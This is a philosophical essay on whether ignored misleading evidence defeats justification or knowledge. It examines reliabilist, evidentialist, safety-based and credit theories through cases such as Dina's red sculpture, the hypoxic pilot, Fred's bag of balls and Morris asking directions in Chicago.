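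Constantin's description fits Dina if she thinks over what Steph has said and wrongly dismisses it, but not if she is so stubborn that the remark has no effect on her thinking. If a process includes only what causes a belief, the stubborn Dina's process does not include the remark. Loughrist answers that a method can include things that make no causal difference, such as dim light when someone correctly judges a grey object to be grey and would have done so in bright light too. Luzon and Roth doubt the example because they think it more natural to say that the object's colour and the dim light are each enough to cause the belief, which would make the light a cause.

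Even if the process has changed, it may not have become unreliable. In some museum, the attendants might tell visitors as a joke that coloured sculptures are white, so that 95 of every 100 such warnings are false. A visitor who ignores these warnings and trusts her eyes will be right 95 times in 100. But if this is her first visit and she doesn't know about the joke, she has as much reason to believe the attendants as she would anywhere else, so her belief seems no better justified than Dina's. A reliabilist can get that result by measuring reliability over museums in general, but would need a reason for choosing the wider range besides the fact that it gives the right answer. Goldman's account faces the same problem here, since believing these attendants is not a reliable process.

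The process-switching reply has a further problem if we describe Dina's process as *seeing that* the sculpture is red. Nobody can see that a white sculpture is red, so this process never produces a false belief, and neither does seeing that it is red while ignoring Steph. The reply therefore needs a description on which the process can produce false beliefs, and a reason to include the ignored warning in that description.

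### Two readings on Mars

Luzon and Roth try to supply both by asking which other beliefs a given belief should be compared with. In their main example, two explorers on Mars, Una and Bianca, take a reading from a reliable thermometer and both believe it. Bianca then takes a second reading, which disagrees with the first. She stores the figure but ignores it and keeps her belief. Una never learns of the second reading. Una seems justified and Bianca no longer does, but both would be wrong in exactly the same circumstances, whenever the first reading is wrong.

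Whether Bianca's belief is of a reliable kind depends on which beliefs count as similar to it. Suppose the thermometer is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. Of everyone who believes a first reading, 95% are right. But among people who have taken a second reading and found that it disagrees, the first reading is right only about half the time. In 10,000 pairs of readings, we would expect 475 in which only the first is right, 475 in which only the second is right, and 25 in which both are wrong.

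Luzon and Roth favour the second comparison. They call two beliefs globally similar if they belong to overall states of mind with similar causal histories and occupy similar places in them. Evidence that a person has received and ignored is part of her overall state of mind, so it matters even if it had no effect on the belief. On the first theory they consider, a belief is justified if the expected share of truths among globally similar beliefs, based on objective chances, is high enough. Dina is grouped with other people who have heard such a warning and ignored it, most of whom are wrong. If Cora then corrects Steph, Dina is grouped with people who have heard both the warning and the correction, and most of those who trust their eyes are right. Harry's unused talent for predicting Unger does not count against his belief, because people with such a talent are generally right about the trees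 they see.

Similar beliefs do not all have to be true, which deals with the point about *seeing that*. Luzon and Roth suggest that recent causes of a person's state of mind, such as how the sculpture looks to Dina, should count for more than remote ones, such as its real colour. Similar beliefs can also differ in content. Suppose a bag holds a hundred slips of paper, half bearing theorems and half bearing provably false formulas, and you draw one and believe what it says. If you draw a theorem, your belief could not have been false, but it is very similar to the false belief you would have formed if you had drawn a slip with a false formula. This also explains how learning about the lack of oxygen could defeat the belief of the pilot flying to Hawaii, since many pilots who learn the same thing have drawn wrong conclusions from their gauges.

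The theory works well so far, but it also lets ignored evidence justify a belief. Suppose your dislike of someone leads you to believe that a remark of theirs was stupid. You then get excellent evidence that it was stupid, but you ignore it and go on believing out of dislike. Most people who hold such a belief and have evidence that good are right, so your belief now counts as reliable. It seems absurd that you could become justified in this way. Luzon and Roth think this problem is harder than the original one, because any notion of similarity that lets ignored evidence count against a belief seems to let it count in the belief's favour too.

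They solve this by using two notions of similarity. Beliefs are locally similar if they have similar causes, whatever else is in the believer's mind. A justified belief must be reliable both among locally similar beliefs and among globally similar ones. Bianca's belief passes the local test but fails the global one. The belief based on dislike fails the local test, because dislike is a poor guide to whether a remark is stupid.

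Luzon and Roth add that the belief must pass both tests for a sufficiently shared reason. They imagine someone who expects a coin to land heads about half the time because he assumes it is fair. The first few flips alternate strictly between heads and tails, which suggests that the coin is not random, but he takes no notice. His expectation is reliable given its own basis, since fair coins land heads about half the time. It is also reliable given everything he has observed, since alternating coins do the same. But these reasons are unrelated, and it is a coincidence that they support the same expectation.

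Luzon and Roth reject a stricter rule, on which every larger part of a person's evidence must also support the belief. In their example, a teacher has information about all 40 of her students and wants to know whether more than 80% are doing well. She looks at 10 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 9 are. Her conclusion that more than 80% are doing well is true, since 34 of the 40 (85%) are, and it seems justified. But adding only the 5 other students who are struggling would make the figure 9 out of 15, or 60%. The stricter rule would therefore count her belief as unjustified because of a selection that nobody would have made.

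The demand for a shared reason handles these cases, but it is vague. Luzon and Roth allow that either kind of reliability may explain the other, or that something else may explain both, and they do not say how much sharing is enough. They also constrain global similarity but do not define it. Someone who wanted a different verdict on Bianca could choose a similarity that leaves out the second reading, and the main reason to reject this choice is our judgment about her. The museum with joking attendants also remains a problem, since visitors who ignore the warnings there are nearly always right.

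### Reliabilist accounts of evidence

Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified if the believer's total evidence supports it. They can simply say that Dina's evidence includes both how the sculpture looks and what Steph told her, and that together these do not support her belief. The simplest hybrid theory requires both a reliable process and total evidence that supports the belief. Requiring only that the process use *some* evidence, as Juan Comesaña proposed in 2010, would not be enough, because the look of the sculpture is evidence. Beddor finds the simplest hybrid unsatisfying because it leaves "evidence" and "support" unexplained and gives no reason why justification should have these two parts. He outlines two theories that try to explain evidence in terms of reliability.

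The first, Reasons Reliabilism, identifies reasons with the inputs to reliable processes. If a reliable process available to Dina tends to turn an experience into a certain belief, the experience gives her a prima facie reason for that belief. Conditionally reliable processes then give her reasons for further beliefs. The look of the sculpture is thus a reason to believe that it is red. Steph's remark is an undercutting defeater because it is a reason to believe that there are red lights, and so that the look of the sculpture is no guide to its colour.

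Beddor takes the rules for combining reasons from Pollock. Every reason is "in" at level 0. At each later level, a reason is "out" if a reason that was in at the previous level defeats it, and is otherwise in. A reason is ultimately undefeated if there is a level from which it stays in. The levels for the case with both Steph's and Cora's testimony are as follows.

| Reason | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and after |
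|---|---|---|---|
| The sculpture looks red | in | out | in |
| Steph's warning | in | out | out |
| Cora's correction | in | in | in |

Dina is therefore justified. Without Cora, Steph's warning would stay in at every level, the look of the sculpture would be out from level 1 onwards, and Dina would not be justified. The view also gives the right result in Harry's case. His talent would lead him to suspend judgment, but it would not produce a belief that there is no tree or that his eyes are misleading him, so it gives him no defeater. Graham and Lyons's *The Structure of Defeat* also examines what reliabilists can take from Pollock.

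One cost is that the theory has no built-in place for probabilities, and Beddor grants that epistemologists have reason to want one. Luzon and Roth raise a different objection to theories built on reasons: what a piece of evidence supports can depend on what else one knows. If a friend gives you an excuse for missing your birthday party, that is some reason to think she wanted to come. If she later gives you a second, different excuse, the two together suggest that she did not. Beddor could perhaps describe a process that takes both excuses as its input, but then the result would depend more on that process and less on the rules for combining reasons. On his theory, Steph's warning is a reason only because some reliable process uses testimony like hers, so it too needs a principled way to deal with the joking attendants.

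Beddor's second theory is about credences, or degrees of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. One measure, the Brier score, is the square of the credence's distance from that number, so a lower score is better. A process is reliable if the credences it forms tend to be accurate. The theory accounts for evidence through conditionalization, the rule that after learning *E*, one's new credence in *H* should be one's old credence in *H* and *E* together, divided by one's old credence in *E*.

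Suppose that of 1,000 sculptures that look red, 950 are red and 50 are white ones under red lights. The staff issue warnings for 45 of the white ones and, by mistake, for 5 of the red ones. If Dina's credences match these figures, she starts with a credence of 0.95 that the sculpture is red, and conditionalizing on a warning lowers it to 5/50, or 0.1. Over all 50 warnings, her average Brier score would be about 0.81 if she ignored them and stayed at 0.95, but 0.09 if she conditionalized. In Beddor's story, the sculpture is one of the five red ones that get a warning, so ignoring the warning leaves her closer to the truth this time, even though it is a much less reliable policy.

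Conditionalizing does well here partly because Dina's starting credences match the facts. In 2020, R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew proved more generally that for any plan that combines starting credences with some other way of revising them, some conditionalizing plan is more accurate whatever the world is like. But they score a plan by adding the accuracy of the earlier credences to that of the later ones. If only the later credences count, there is no such guarantee, and Beddor does not claim to have shown that reliabilists must count both. He suggests that it may be enough if conditionalizing is normally the most reliable method.

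Another difficulty is that reliabilists have required only that processes be reliable *enough*, and people rarely conditionalize exactly. Beddor tentatively answers that a justified credence or belief must come from the most reliable process available to the person. Most people can at least roughly adjust to their total evidence, whereas Dina does not adjust at all. But Luzon and Roth object to any theory on which justification means being as reliable as one can be, and they object to Goldman's account for the same reason. The teacher who looked at 10 students could have looked at all 40, yet her belief still seems justified.

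The two theories also differ on whether evidence itself can be defeated. Under standard conditionalization, once Dina has learned that the sculpture looked red to her, her credence in that stays at 1 whatever she learns later. Even if Cora gave her good evidence that Dina was remembering a different sculpture, she would have to remain certain that this one had looked red to her. Reasons Reliabilism lets her doubt it, because it allows any reason to be defeated.

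## Whether knowledge can survive an unreasonable refusal to doubt

Goldman, Beddor, and Luzon and Roth all try to explain how a warning can make a reliably formed belief unjustified. Lasonen Aarnio suggests that externalists may not need such an explanation for knowledge. She argues that a person who stubbornly ignores strong misleading evidence can be unreasonable and still have knowledge.

One of her examples is Suzy, who is in much the same position as Dina at the museum. She knows from looking at an object that it is red, and she keeps her belief when a trustworthy authority tells her, wrongly, that red lamps are shining on it. Another is Fred, who puts one red ball and one black ball into a bag. He then draws a ball and puts it back 10,000 times, and sees a red ball every time. This is possible, though the odds against it are a number with more than 3,000 digits. Fred still believes,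 correctly, that there is a black ball in the bag.

Suzy's evidence would usually count as an undercutting defeater and Fred's as a rebutting one. Most philosophers would say that neither of them still has knowledge.

### A belief as safe as before

Lasonen Aarnio tests that verdict against a simple theory on which knowledge is safe belief. Her argument about Suzy has five steps.

1. A person knows something if she believes it and could not easily have formed a false belief in a relevantly similar way.
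2. Before the warning, Suzy knew that the object was red, so she could not easily have been wrong about its colour.
3. After the warning, she simply keeps her belief, on the same basis as before.
4. Keeping it adds no risk of error, as long as she could not easily have switched to believing that the object was some other colour.
5. Her belief is therefore still safe, and she still knows.

Suzy might easily have given up her belief when she heard the warning, but this does not affect the fourth step, because someone who suspends judgment has not formed a false belief. Fred, however, could easily have ended up with a false belief if the draws could easily have persuaded him that there was no black ball, and Lasonen Aarnio allows that he might therefore lose his knowledge. Oddly, this makes Fred's knowledge more secure the more stubborn he is.

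A critic could deny the third step by arguing, as some reliabilists would about Dina, that in ignoring the warning Suzy switches to a method that often leads to false beliefs. Lasonen Aarnio replies that a method that is bad in general can still be safe in particular surroundings. For example, a barometer that is accurate only when the air pressure is low would be a poor instrument for most people, but it could not easily mislead someone who used it only at high altitude.

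One could also resist the argument by counting more cases as close to Suzy's. John Hawthorne has suggested that similar experiences might help make two cases close, so that Suzy's case would be close to cases in which people hear such a warning and it is true. Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, object that this would make too many cases close. Suppose you are watching the Northern Lights with normal eyesight, and a neuroscientist wrongly tells you that you have taken a hallucinogen. Your belief would become unsafe only if cases in which you hear the same thing and really are hallucinating counted as close to yours just because you hear the same thing. But if similar experiences matter that much, it is hard to see why the case of a brain in a vat with exactly your experiences would not threaten everything you know by sight.

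Luzon and Roth answer that such sceptical scenarios are very unlikely, so they do little harm even if they count as similar. This answer seems fair. It also means that safety alone cannot settle the dispute, because the safety of Suzy's belief depends on whether the warning she ignored helps determine which beliefs are similar to hers.

### Why the stubborn believer is still at fault

Lasonen Aarnio does not defend Suzy's conduct. She holds that reasonable people manage their beliefs by policies that tend to produce knowledge and avoid error across a wide range of normal cases. Warnings like the one Suzy heard are often true, so a policy of ignoring them leads to many false beliefs. Normal cases are those in worlds broadly like the one we think we live in, so a brain in a vat can reasonably trust its experiences even though they are illusions.

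A person can be unreasonable even when following a method that never fails. Take the rule "If you see that an object is red, believe that it is, whatever anyone says about the light." As with Dina's sculpture, nobody who really sees that the object is red can be wrong. But people who adopt the rule will also tend to believe that an object is red when they only seem to see that it is, and they will often be wrong when someone has warned them about the light. Lasonen Aarnio concludes that a good method is not always a good one to adopt.

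She compares Suzy to a mountaineer who makes the first ascent of a very hard route on Annapurna by carrying no spare gas and turning back very late. With a heavier bag she could not have climbed the most difficult section. The mountaineer reached the summit, but we can still criticise her, because she wants to climb many mountains and this is a bad way to do that.

If Suzy does know, we need to explain why nearly everyone thinks she doesn't. Lasonen Aarnio's explanation is that people ordinarily know things *because* they are reasonable. Being unreasonable is therefore usually a good sign that someone lacks knowledge, and we still treat it as one in the unusual cases where it misleads us. We may also hesitate to say that Suzy knows because saying so sounds like praise and might encourage her to ignore the next warning.

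### The pilot and the oxygen warning

Suzy's warning is about the light, whereas the pilot flying to Hawaii has higher-order evidence, which is about her own thinking. Elga (2008) discusses her case in *Lucky to be rational* and points out that pilots often cannot tell when they have hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning), and that some feel more relaxed and confident than usual. Her altitude suggests that she may have reasoned in ways she herself thinks are bad, so Elga holds that she should become much less confident, even if her calculation was flawless.

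Lasonen Aarnio's argument depends on why the pilot was unaffected. If the air really was dangerously thin and she was lucky to keep a clear head, she could easily have miscalculated, and her belief may never have been safe. Smithies gives a version without this complication in *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*. His pilot is flying over Arizona and has correctly calculated that he has enough fuel for a detour to the Grand Canyon. A faulty instrument then shows that the cabin pressure is dangerously low, when in fact it is fine. If the pilot ignores the warning, his belief seems as safe as Suzy's.

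Some invented figures show how the policy and the single calculation come apart. Suppose that pilots with enough oxygen are right 99% of the time about whether they have enough fuel, that pilots with hypoxia are right 50% of the time, and that half of the pilots who get a warning really have hypoxia. Of 1,000 pilots who get a warning and ignore it, 500 are unimpaired and 495 of these will be right. The other 500 are impaired and 250 of them will be right. The policy of ignoring the warning is therefore right 74.5% of the time:

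0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.745

If all 1,000 pilots stayed 99% confident in their answers, their average Brier score would be about 0.25. If they all lowered their confidence to 74.5%, it would be about 0.19, which is better. But Smithies's pilot is unimpaired and his answer is correct, so he would score 0.0001 at 99% and 0.065 at 74.5%. Lowering one's confidence is the better policy, though it makes this pilot less accurate.

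A colleague on the ground who hears only that a pilot has concluded, after getting a warning, that he has enough fuel should be about 74.5% confident that he is right. If he then radios her the readings and she does the calculation herself, she can be 99% confident, and the state of his brain no longer matters. The pilot has the readings too, but he has no better assurance than she had at first that anyone has calculated correctly from them.

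Schoenfield's *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (2018) gives a general account of this split. The standard way to evaluate a rule for revising beliefs is to ask how accurate people would be if they conformed to it. This favours believing what the readings support, regardless of the warning. If unimpaired pilots are wrong 1% of the time, and only because of the instruments, anyone who conformed to the rule would be right 99% of the time, even without enough oxygen. Schoenfield instead asks how accurate people would be if they *planned* to follow the rule. Pilots with hypoxia who plan to believe what the readings support will often fail to do so, so this favours lowering one's confidence. She compares their plan to planning a holiday on the moon, which would be more exciting than camping, though making the plan is unlikely to do any good.

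Lasonen-Aarnio can accept all of this, since she agrees that ignoring warnings is a bad policy and her claim about knowledge concerns the individual belief. Process reliabilists have more difficulty, because the pilot's process is 99% reliable if they describe it as calculating with enough oxygen, but 74.5% reliable if they describe it as calculating and then ignoring a warning.

### Knowing when it is unlikely that one knows

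Baker-Hytch and Benton also think that knowledge can survive misleading evidence, but they explain the believer's fault differently. They start from the norm that one must not believe what one does not know, and derive from it a second norm, that one must give up a belief if one comes to think it is not knowledge. Similarly, drivers who accept that they must stop at red lights must also stop when they think the light is red. A driver who thinks it is red and carries on is irrational, even if it is green. If Suzy decides that she doesn't know the object's colour and still believes that it is red, she breaks the second norm. But if she is mistaken and does know, she has not broken the first.

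This account works best for people who take the warning seriously. If Suzy is too stubborn ever to think she lacks knowledge, she doesn't break the second norm. Baker-Hytch and Benton accept this, and add that whether her habit is bad depends on how often it leads her to believe things she doesn't know. So they seem to need something like Lasonen Aarnio's account as well to criticise the most stubborn believers.

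Fred's case comes from a book Timothy Williamson published in 2000. Borges (2019) points out in *Knowledge, Despite Evidence to the Contrary* that Williamson held there that later evidence can destroy knowledge. But he has since argued that a person can know something even though it is almost certain, on her evidence, that she does not know it. Moeller (2014) explains one of his arguments in *Defeasible Knowledge*. Suppose a woman knows each of 500 claims, but for each there is a 1% chance, on her evidence, that she does not know it. If these chances are independent, the probability that she knows all 500 is less than 1%. Yet if people can always come to know a conjunction by deducing it from claims they know, she can know that all 500 are true.

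Williamson left open how many supposed cases of defeat are like this. Luzon and Roth list a 2024 work of his among those that treat defeat as impossible, or at least rarer than people generally believe.

Lasonen Aarnio considered using improbability to explain our intuitions about defeat. This explanation fits Suzy's case, because the authority's testimony makes it likely that red lamps are shining and that she is right only by luck, if at all. It fits Fred's case less well, because he formed his belief by looking into the bag, and the draws give no reason to doubt that method. This is one reason Lasonen Aarnio appeals to reasonableness instead.

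### Dismissing the evidence as misleading

If Fred still knows that there is a black ball in the bag, he can infer that any evidence against it is misleading. He then seems to have no reason to pay attention to the draws or to any other evidence against his belief. Anyone who had ever known something could dismiss all later evidence against it in the same way. Borges traces this worry about dogmatism to Saul Kripke and Gilbert Harman in the early 1970s.

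Philosophers who accept that knowledge can be defeated can answer that the draws have already destroyed Fred's knowledge by the time he reasons like this, so he can no longer use it as a premise. Lasonen-Aarnio cannot say this, but she can say that dismissing evidence in this way is a bad policy. People who adopt it will also use it when they only seem to know something, and the evidence they dismiss will then often be right. This explains why nobody should imitate Fred, but she would still have to accept that he can have a valid argument from something he knows and be unreasonable to believe its conclusion.

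But ignoring contrary evidence is not always a mistake. Borges describes Liz, who has a throbbing headache. Her father, a psychiatrist, tells her that she has no headache and that her subconscious is playing tricks on her after the death of her dog. Liz is surely entitled to go on believing that her head hurts. Those who think contrary evidence can defeat knowledge need a principled explanation of why Liz keeps her knowledge despite her father's testimony if Suzy loses hers because of the authority's. Lasonen Aarnio could say that Liz is following a good policy, because people are very rarely wrong about whether they have a headache.

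### Believing what one thinks one should not

Suppose Suzy accepts that red lamps are probably shining on the object, but can't stop believing that it is red. If she still knows that it is red, she might truly say, "It is red, but I shouldn't believe that it is." This sounds incoherent, and some philosophers would count it against any view that allows it. Lasonen Aarnio, like Baker-Hytch and Benton, can reply that Suzy is irrational, but that people can know things irrationally.

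Smithies draws a distinction that makes some of these combinations less strange. He thinks it is always irrational to believe something while believing that one's evidence does not support it, but that it can be rational to believe something while suspecting that one believes it for bad reasons. A mother may know that the evidence supports her son's innocence and also have reason to suspect that wishful thinking convinced her. She can coherently think that her belief is correct even though she holds it for bad reasons.

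Smithies does not think this excuses the pilot. If the pilot decided that he must have been lucky enough to get the right answer with an impaired brain, he would only be adding a second dogmatic belief to the first. Smithies objects that on Lasonen-Aarnio's view the pilot could reach this conclusion from what he knows.

### Whether the stubborn pilot ever knew

Smithies still agrees with her that the pilot's evidence is as strong after the warning as before, because the readings entail that there is enough fuel, and adding a premise about oxygen cannot undo an entailment. He also agrees that if the pilot is stubborn enough, the warning does not change how the pilot holds his belief. He concludes that the stubborn pilot never knew there was enough fuel, even before the warning, so the warning does not destroy any knowledge.

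On Smithies's view, a belief is knowledge only if it is properly based on good evidence, which requires a general disposition to believe what the evidence supports. Someone might believe, on good evidence, that red wine in moderation is healthy, but so dogmatically that no new study would change his mind. Smithies says that this person's belief is not knowledge. The stubborn pilot lacks knowledge for a similar reason. Even with plenty of oxygen, he could easily make a slip in his arithmetic, and Smithies thinks he would also ignore a co-pilot who pointed it out. An open-minded pilot who does the same sum does know that he has enough fuel, but loses this knowledge when the warning leads him to give up his belief.

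Smithies adds that the pilot ought to suspend judgment. A perfectly rational being could keep the belief and still know, because it would never be stubborn when the evidence was really against it. Human beings have good reason to doubt that they can avoid such stubbornness, so they should take the second-best option and suspend judgment. He compares the pilot to Professor Procrastinate, who has been asked to review a book. Accepting and finishing on time would be best, but if he accepts he will probably never finish, so he should decline.

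Smithies argues that knowledge requires good dispositions, partly because nobody can know Fermat's Last Theorem by wishful thinking, even though a belief in it could not have been false. Lasonen Aarnio can agree, since her condition also rules out similar false beliefs about other things, and a wishful thinker could easily have believed a false theorem. Smithies's point about the value of knowledge is harder to answer. If the pilot knows that he has enough fuel, he seems entitled to act on that knowledge, yet his family could justly be angry at him for flying on. Lasonen Aarnio has to say that knowing something does not always make it reasonable to rely on it.

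Smithies's own view has a consequence that is also hard to accept. Suppose two pilots do the same sum correctly from the same readings, and neither ever gets a warning. One may know that he has enough fuel while the other does not, merely because the second would have been stubborn if a warning had come. The argument also assumes that the second pilot's stubbornness is general. A pilot might distrust only cabin-pressure alarms, because he thinks they go off too often, but listen to a co-pilot who finds a mistake in his arithmetic. His belief would then be sensitive to the ordinary errors that Smithies describes, and it would be much less clear why he did not know that he had enough fuel.

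## When a true belief is to the believer's credit

Smithies denies that the stubborn pilot knows he has enough fuel, because the pilot would have ignored other evidence too. According to credit theories of knowledge, whether he knows depends instead on what explains his success on this occasion, because people know something only if getting it right was their own doing and not luck. Someone who ignores a good warning and turns out to be right is a hard case for these theories, because ability and luck both seem to have helped.

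### Greco's three conditions

Greco uses credit to explain why people judge two similar beliefs differently. A woman drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in her apartment building and a few minutes later believes, correctly, that it is in the basement. The bag could have caught on something, though this is extremely unlikely, and many people would say that she knows where it is. She also has a lottery ticket with one chance in ten million of winning, and believes, correctly, that she will lose. Many people would say that she doesn't know this, even though her evidence seems just as strong. According to Greco, she is right about the bag because she reasoned well, whereas she seems to be right about the lottery by chance.

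But she reasoned well both times, so Greco needs to say when a success happens *because of* a person's abilities. He turns to Joel Feinberg's work on moral blame. When we blame someone for a fire, we imply that she caused it, but every fire has many causes, including the oxygen in the air. We pick out the salient cause, the one that matters most in explaining the event. A cause is more salient if it is abnormal, so sparks may explain a fire in a library but not in a welding shop, where sparks are normal. Salience also depends on our interests. If an engine is smoking, we look for a part we can replace, and blame the carburettor. Greco adds that salience in this sense does not depend on what anyone is thinking about.

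On his theory, a person deserves intellectual credit for believing the truth about something only if three conditions hold:

1. Believing the truth about it has intellectual value.
2. We can ascribe the true belief to the person.
3. The true belief reveals the person's reliable cognitive character, meaning that this character is an important part of what brought it about.

The third condition matters most, as two imaginary catches by the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr. show. In one, Griffey runs at full speed towards the wall, leaps and catches the ball as he dives. In the other, he trips and falls on his face, and the ball bounces off his head and drops into his glove. Both catches have athletic value, since they deny the other team a hit, and Griffey made both of them. But only the diving catch reveals his great ability, so he deserves credit only for that one.

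Greco treats many cases of accidentally true belief like the catch off Griffey's head. For example, a man looks at a watch that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and correctly believes that it is three o'clock. He can read a watch, but the coincidence is so odd that it replaces his ability as the salient cause of his being right. But a detective still deserves credit for solving a crime if an unlikely coincidence reminds him of a neglected clue. Greco suggests that people lose credit when something odd happens between their having the evidence and their being right, but not when something odd gave them the evidence.

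It is less clear what Greco should say about Agnes, who believed her thermometer although a neighbour had told her it was broken. She was right because the thermometer worked and she knew how to read it, not because of the neighbour's odd mistake. According to *Greco's explanatory salience contextualism revisited* (2023), however, Greco first held that abilities must explain why the person has a true belief *rather than a false belief or no belief at all*. Agnes's skill with dials explains why her belief is true rather than false. But to explain why she has a belief at all, we must mention that she ignored the neighbour, and ignoring reliable people is not an ability.

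### Directions in Chicago

Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection to credit theories concerns Morris, a visitor who has just arrived at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the city extremely well and tells him it is two blocks east. Morris believes this without hesitation. Lackey thinks Morris now knows where the tower is, but that the passer-by deserves the credit.

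Her objection poses a dilemma for credit theories, because they also have to account for Henry, who looks at the one real barn among many fakes. Henry's eyesight contributed much more to his true belief than Morris contributed to his own. Any standard for credit therefore seems either to exclude Morris or to include Henry, who is supposed not to know.

Riggs (2008), in *Two problems of easy credit*, answers that Lackey confuses credit with praise. On his account, people deserve credit for an outcome if we can attribute it to them as agents. A chess grandmaster who plays to win against his nine-year-old, who learned the game that day, will win easily. Nobody would praise him for it, but the win is attributable to him and was not luck.

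Riggs thinks two kinds of luck prevent an outcome from being attributable to someone. One is the luck of a correct guess, where chance explains the success. The other is accident, where the person did not mean to do what he did. But people can succeed non-accidentally without thinking about what they are doing. A good driver checks her mirrors and adjusts her speed out of habit, and if she avoids a crash, we still attribute that to her.

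Riggs says that Morris must do "enough" to get credit for his true belief. He imagines that a child falls into a river and the current carries her to where he is standing. He lifts her out with little effort. The river has done more than he has to bring her to safety, but he has still saved her. Similarly, the passer-by may have done much more than Morris to give Morris a true belief, but both can have credit for it.

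But Riggs also thinks Morris must do more than Lackey describes. Riggs denies that Morris knows where the tower is if he believes the first stranger he meets without any thought. To support this, he imagines that someone then asks Morris the way to the tower. A sensible Morris would say that somebody had just told him it was two blocks east, and might add that he didn't know if this was right. Morris can also walk east without believing that the tower is there, if he has all day and would like to see it first.

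Most people who ask for directions do more than this. They notice if the speaker hesitates or seems shifty, and they compare the answer with what they already know. Lackey points out that Morris could just as easily have asked a liar. Riggs replies that what matters is whether Morris could just as easily have *believed* a liar.

This is a good reply if Morris is alert. But most people believe a new acquaintance who tells them her name, and would probably not notice if she were lying. So either very little alertness is enough for knowledge, or we know fewer names than we thought. Riggs also says little about how to exclude Henry, who is at least as alert as Morris.

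Riggs's discussion of driving is more useful for cases where people ignore warnings. The ability to drive safely includes watching the mirrors and the other cars. Riggs says that if a good driver fails to do this on one journey, her safe arrival is luck, even though she has the ability. The ability to use instruments plausibly includes paying attention to people who say that an instrument is broken. If so, Agnes did not exercise that ability when she ignored her neighbour, and her success is not attributable to her.

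### Choosing when to shoot

Ernest Sosa's version of the credit theory allows a less severe verdict on Agnes, because it separates two abilities that Riggs treats as one. Sosa compares belief to archery. A shot is accurate if it hits the target and skilful if the archer shoots well. Sosa calls it *apt* if it hits because the archer shot well. A skilful shot can hit without being apt, for example if the wind blows it off course and then happens to blow it back towards the target.

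Hunters also have to choose which shots to take. Suppose a hunter sees a deer at the edge of her range in fading light, where she would usually miss. She shoots anyway and, thanks to her skill with the bow, hits it. The shot is apt, but she was foolish to take it. Another hunter might judge her chances perfectly and still miss because the deer moves. Sosa thinks the best kind of success is when the hunter hits the deer both because she is a good shot and because she correctly judged that she would probably hit it.

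Believing something is like taking a shot, and suspending judgment is like holding one's fire. People can misjudge the risk of error by believing too readily or by being too cautious. Agnes was right because she read the dial competently, so her belief is plausibly apt. But a competent judge of her chances would have waited until she could check the thermometer, so Agnes deserves credit for reading the dial but not for deciding to rely on it.

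Sosa does not require good judgement about risk for every kind of knowledge. He thinks a patient like Block's superblindsighter, who simply finds true beliefs about his blind field coming to him, could have a basic kind of knowledge without assessing any risk. He even suggests that someone taking an eye test might have very basic knowledge of letters too blurred to read with confidence, if their guesses were reliable enough.

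### Credit for assessing risk

*Risk Sensitive Credit*, a paper in the journal *Erkenntnis*, treats risk assessment as essential to all knowledge. On its account, a true belief is to someone's credit if their own abilities assess the risk of error and they believe correctly because this assessment indicates a reasonably low chance of error. The assessment need not be conscious. For example, our visual system may interpret a small furry animal glimpsed in a wood as a squirrel, but one glimpsed at home as a cat. The paper cites vision research suggesting that the brain weighs probabilities in this way. The author therefore thinks that even a superblindsighter's brain might be assessing risk.

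This is meant to solve Lackey's dilemma. Morris knows something about how people give directions, including that those who don't know the way usually say so. He can also see that the passer-by is sober and that the answer sounds sensible. His estimate that there is little risk of error is about right. Henry's is wrong because he assumes he is in ordinary countryside, where nearly everything that looks like a barn is a barn.

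Greco had also said that Henry loses credit because of his surroundings, where his eyesight is not a reliable way to identify barns. *Risk Sensitive Credit* objects that a dangerous environment need not prevent someone from using an ability. If the baseball player Derek Jeter hits a home run in a war zone, where something could easily have distracted him, the hit still shows his skill as a batter. Similarly, Henry's eyes are working well. The paper instead attributes Henry's loss of credit to his estimate of the risk.

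The paper accepts that nobody could reasonably criticize Henry for this estimate. It compares him to a security company that inspects a mansion before a party and declares it safe, unaware that a malicious neighbour has hidden grizzly bears in the basement. The company is not to blame, but its assessment is wrong.

However, we can judge an assessment of risk by whether it is reasonable given the person's information or by whether it matches the real risk. Henry's is reasonable but does not match. The real risk that Agnes's thermometer is wrong is small, but an expert has told her that it is broken, so she should think the risk is large. If she unthinkingly treats it as small, she is accurate only by luck, and the author says that such an assessment earns no credit. If she takes the warning seriously, she will suspend judgment and have no true belief to get credit for. Either way, the theory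 gives her no credit for a belief about the temperature until she finds better evidence about the thermometer. This seems the right verdict on her decision to rely on it. But the theory now makes credit depend on two standards, and the author does not explain how they fit together.

*Greco's explanatory salience contextualism revisited* reports that Greco gave up the view that abilities must be the salient cause, because it could not handle fake-barn cases and because he could not satisfactorily say how much salience an ability needs. The paper argues that he could have kept his main idea by replacing causal explanation with an abductive notion, one connected with inference to the best explanation.

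### Four believers compared

Suppose four people have true beliefs. The first guessed the result of a coin toss and convinced himself that he was right. The second and third, Casper and Maud, are clairvoyants. Casper's tests of his power all seemed to fail, and Maud's friends gave her scientific evidence that no such power exists. The fourth, Vera, compared her thermometer with the weather station's figures on 100 mornings, found it accurate to within a degree on 98 of them, and now believes its reading. The theories suggest the following answers.

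| | Is an ability of the believer's the salient cause? | Is the success attributable to the believer? | Did skill produce it, and did good judgement guide it? | Did a sound assessment of risk lead to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guesser | No | No | Neither | No |
| Casper | Perhaps | Probably not | Perhaps skill, but not judgement | No |
| Maud | Perhaps | Probably not | Perhaps skill, but not judgement | No |
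| Vera | Yes, if credit can be shared | Yes | Both | Yes |

The theories agree about the guesser and largely agree about Vera. The people who built her thermometer contributed more than she did to her being right this morning, but she did enough to meet Riggs's standard because she found out that the thermometer was accurate before she trusted it. Some critics still think such cases cause trouble for credit theories. In *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4*, Vaesen (2011) adds extended cognition, in which tools take over part of a person's thinking, to the counterexamples already presented from innate knowledge, testimony and perception.

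The cases of Casper and Maud are harder for a theory based on salience. Their clairvoyance is reliable but extraordinary, and extraordinary causes are especially salient. If someone asked why Maud was right about the President, the natural answer would be that she is clairvoyant. So she seems to deserve more credit on Greco's test the stranger her power is, unless he can deny that this power is part of her character.

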